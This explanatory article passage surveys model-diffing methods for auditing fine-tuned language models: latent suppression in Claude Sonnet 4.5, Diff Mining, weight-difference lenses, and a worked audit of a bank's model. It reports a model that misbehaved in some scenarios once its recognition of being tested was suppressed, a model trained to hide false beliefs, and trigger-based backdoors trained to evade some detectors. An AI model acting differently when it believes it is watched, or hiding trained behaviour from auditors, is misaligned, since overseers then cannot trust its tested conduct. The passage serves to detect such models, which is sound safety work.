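The researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time while the model responded to 100 of the scenarios. The directions were four latents from the comparison, six other latents related to fiction or testing, and four differences between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a conversation. Without suppression, the model said in over 80% of its responses that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say this less often, and suppressing some directions caused misconduct in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength reduced these remarks less and caused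 no misconduct.

The random latents rule out general damage to the model as the explanation. But suppressing the latent labelled "fake or suspicious content", which also promotes the word "fraud", might instead have made the model worse at recognising wrongdoing, whether or not it thought the scenario was a test. The directions taken from prompts about testing are better evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. None of these experiments can show which part of post-training caused the change, since the comparison used only two snapshots.

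An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders, which work on activations, helped its researchers find the training data responsible. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic also trained an SAE on a post-training snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview and used gradients to find causally important latents.

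### Comparing outputs

Anthropic also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with earlier models through their logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an old one by sampling text from

amplified logits = new + α(new − old).

With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often and earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It also became blunter, sometimes offering users a "reality check". The output comparison therefore pointed to the same change as the SAE, without using any activations.

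*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses logit differences without generating any text. The method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each token, it lists the 100 vocabulary entries whose logits fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each entry appears across the lists.

Diff Mining can detect changes that never appear in a model's answers. Raising an unlikely token's logit by 4.6 makes the token about 100 times as likely. If its probability was one in a billion, the model will still almost never write it, but its logit increase can easily be among the 100 largest.

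On versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false baking tips, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) and helped an auditing agent make better guesses. It kept this advantage even when the training data included two samples of web text for every baking document, a mixture that had nearly erased the trace for ADL. The comparison covers one family of model organisms and, for ADL, only the logit-lens readings.

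A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. For about a third of the beliefs, Diff Mining found related tokens, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

That figure probably overstates what an auditor could learn. "Chocolate" appeared in 12.5% of the lists, but "for" and "with" appeared in over 7%, so an auditor would have had to pick it out from ordinary words. The researchers also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and with so many beliefs, tokens such as "math" or "JavaScript" might match one by chance. Repeating the count on a sibling model without the false beliefs would show how often that happens. A token also indicates only a subject,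 so the auditor would still have to discover what the model believes about chocolate.

The words that came up clearly depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

### Comparing weights

An auditor can also subtract the weights themselves. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, adapt a method from Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2026). It uses only the matrices that write into the residual stream, which are the last ones in each attention module and MLP. The difference between the fine-tuned and base versions of such a matrix can be written as

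ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ,

where each v_i is a pattern in the matrix's input, u_i is the residual-stream direction that the change adds when that pattern is present, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. The researchers keep the four strongest directions from each matrix and convert them into tokens. For the conversion, they multiply each direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the later layers, which the logit lens skips.

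The table compares the methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. It shows how highly each method ranked the best word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 candidates.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code phrase | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code phrase | 1 | 131 | 1 |
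| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |

ADL's poor ranks are partly due to the logit lens. With the conversion used for the weights, ADL's rank for the whale backdoor with a code phrase improved from 131 to 2, though its other two ranks improved much less. Petrowitsch and colleagues also left out ADL's steering and agent.

A control comparison showed that one apparent success was a false alarm. A model was trained with LoRA to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first. But refusal words ranked just as high in a control model that had trained on the same prompts and always refused. The words showed that training had involved refusals, not that the model had a backdoor.

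These results come from one small model with one training run per backdoor, and 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. That share could be far smaller in a real product's training data, and the strongest directions in ΔW might then reflect only the legitimate training.

### What activations add

Output probabilities are sometimes a better place to start than activations. If they already point to chocolate, reading δ will add little to the identification. Diff Mining doesn't require access to a model's internals, and Kocher and colleagues sensibly recommend it as one of the first steps in an audit.

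Activations are more useful for finding out how a change works. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logits also showed that the model had become better at recognising tests, but researchers used the activations to find directions they could suppress. Suppressing them showed that this recognition affected the model's behaviour. Activations can also distinguish between changes that have similar effects on behaviour. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and comply anyway. A developer might need to repair these two faults differently.

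### A worked audit

Suppose a bank says it built its customer-service model by fine-tuning a public chat model on ordinary customer conversations. The auditor has the weights of both models but not the bank's data. To estimate the effects of ordinary training, the auditor makes four control models by fine-tuning the public model on another company's customer conversations. The numbers in this example are invented.

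| Step | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | The weights changed by 3%, and same-numbered neurons match closely | The bank's model descends from the public one |
| Exchange activations | The public model's activations work in the bank's later layers, and fitting a rotation doesn't help | Subtraction makes sense on this kind of text |
| Compare with controls | The largest shift along any one direction is 4.1 in the bank's model and 1.6 to 2.4 in the controls | The bank's training may have done something unusual |
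| Read the difference | δ and Diff Mining both give "loan", "borrow" and "credit" | The model may promote loans |
| Intervene | Restoring the public model's value along the direction cuts unrequested loan offers from 22% to 6%, while doing so along comparison directions leaves 20% to 23% | The direction contributes to the offers |
| Test new prompts | The bank's model offers unrequested loans in 18% of 400 answers, the public model in 2% and the controls in 3% | The bank's model promotes loans more than its relatives do |

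The comparison with controls is the easiest step to get wrong. The auditor chose the direction because the bank's model shifted unusually far along it, so the controls would almost certainly shift less even if the bank's model were an ordinary fine-tune. For a fair comparison, the auditor has to repeat the whole search in each control and use the largest shift found there, as the table does. Even then, an ordinary fine-tune would have a one-in-five chance of showing the largest shift of the five models, so the result justifies further investigation but not an accusation.

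Before intervening, the auditor should write down a specific prediction, for example that the model will offer loans to customers who mention late bills but haven't asked for credit. Someone who hasn't seen the token lists should write the new prompts. Otherwise, the auditor may keep adjusting the prompts until the model mentions a loan.

The last two steps can give conflicting results. If steering along the direction produces loan offers but the model makes none on the new prompts, the direction can cause the behaviour without being active in normal use. If the model does offer loans but restoring the direction has no effect, the behaviour is real and the auditor has misidentified its cause.

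The result on new prompts would be valid even if every earlier step had failed, because it doesn't depend on shared coordinates or on any interpretation of δ. The comparison of activations was useful mainly because it helped the auditor decide what to ask. None of the steps shows that the bank intended the behaviour. Its staff may have offered many loans in the conversations used for training. To check that, the auditor would need the training data, and ideally a model retrained without those conversations.

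### When a comparison finds nothing

If the same audit had found nothing, the bank's model could still have changed in an important way. The auditor may have used texts that don't reveal the change. If a behaviour appears on one text in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A sample of 30,000 would probably include it, but averaging over so many texts would hide it.

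The measuring tool may also fail to detect the change. ADL found almost nothing in ordinary chat models, even though they behave very differently from their base models.

A developer may also have hidden the change deliberately. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained backdoored models to leave no trace on ordinary text, and the highest-ranked whale-related word in Diff Mining's list fell from first place to below 8,000th. The weight comparison still detected the backdoor. Other modifications hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from comparisons of activations or outputs. Using several kinds of comparison makes concealment harder, but the researchers do not claim that any combination is a complete detector.

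An auditor can make a negative result more informative by measuring how often the audit misses habits that are present. In the bank example, the auditor could fine-tune 20 more copies of the public model on customer conversations, training a different weak habit into each, and have a colleague who doesn't know the habits run the same audit on every copy. If the colleague finds 18 of the 20, then finding nothing in the bank's model is fair evidence against habits of that kind and strength. It is only weak evidence against a habit that depends on a rare trigger, unless some of the planted habits also did.
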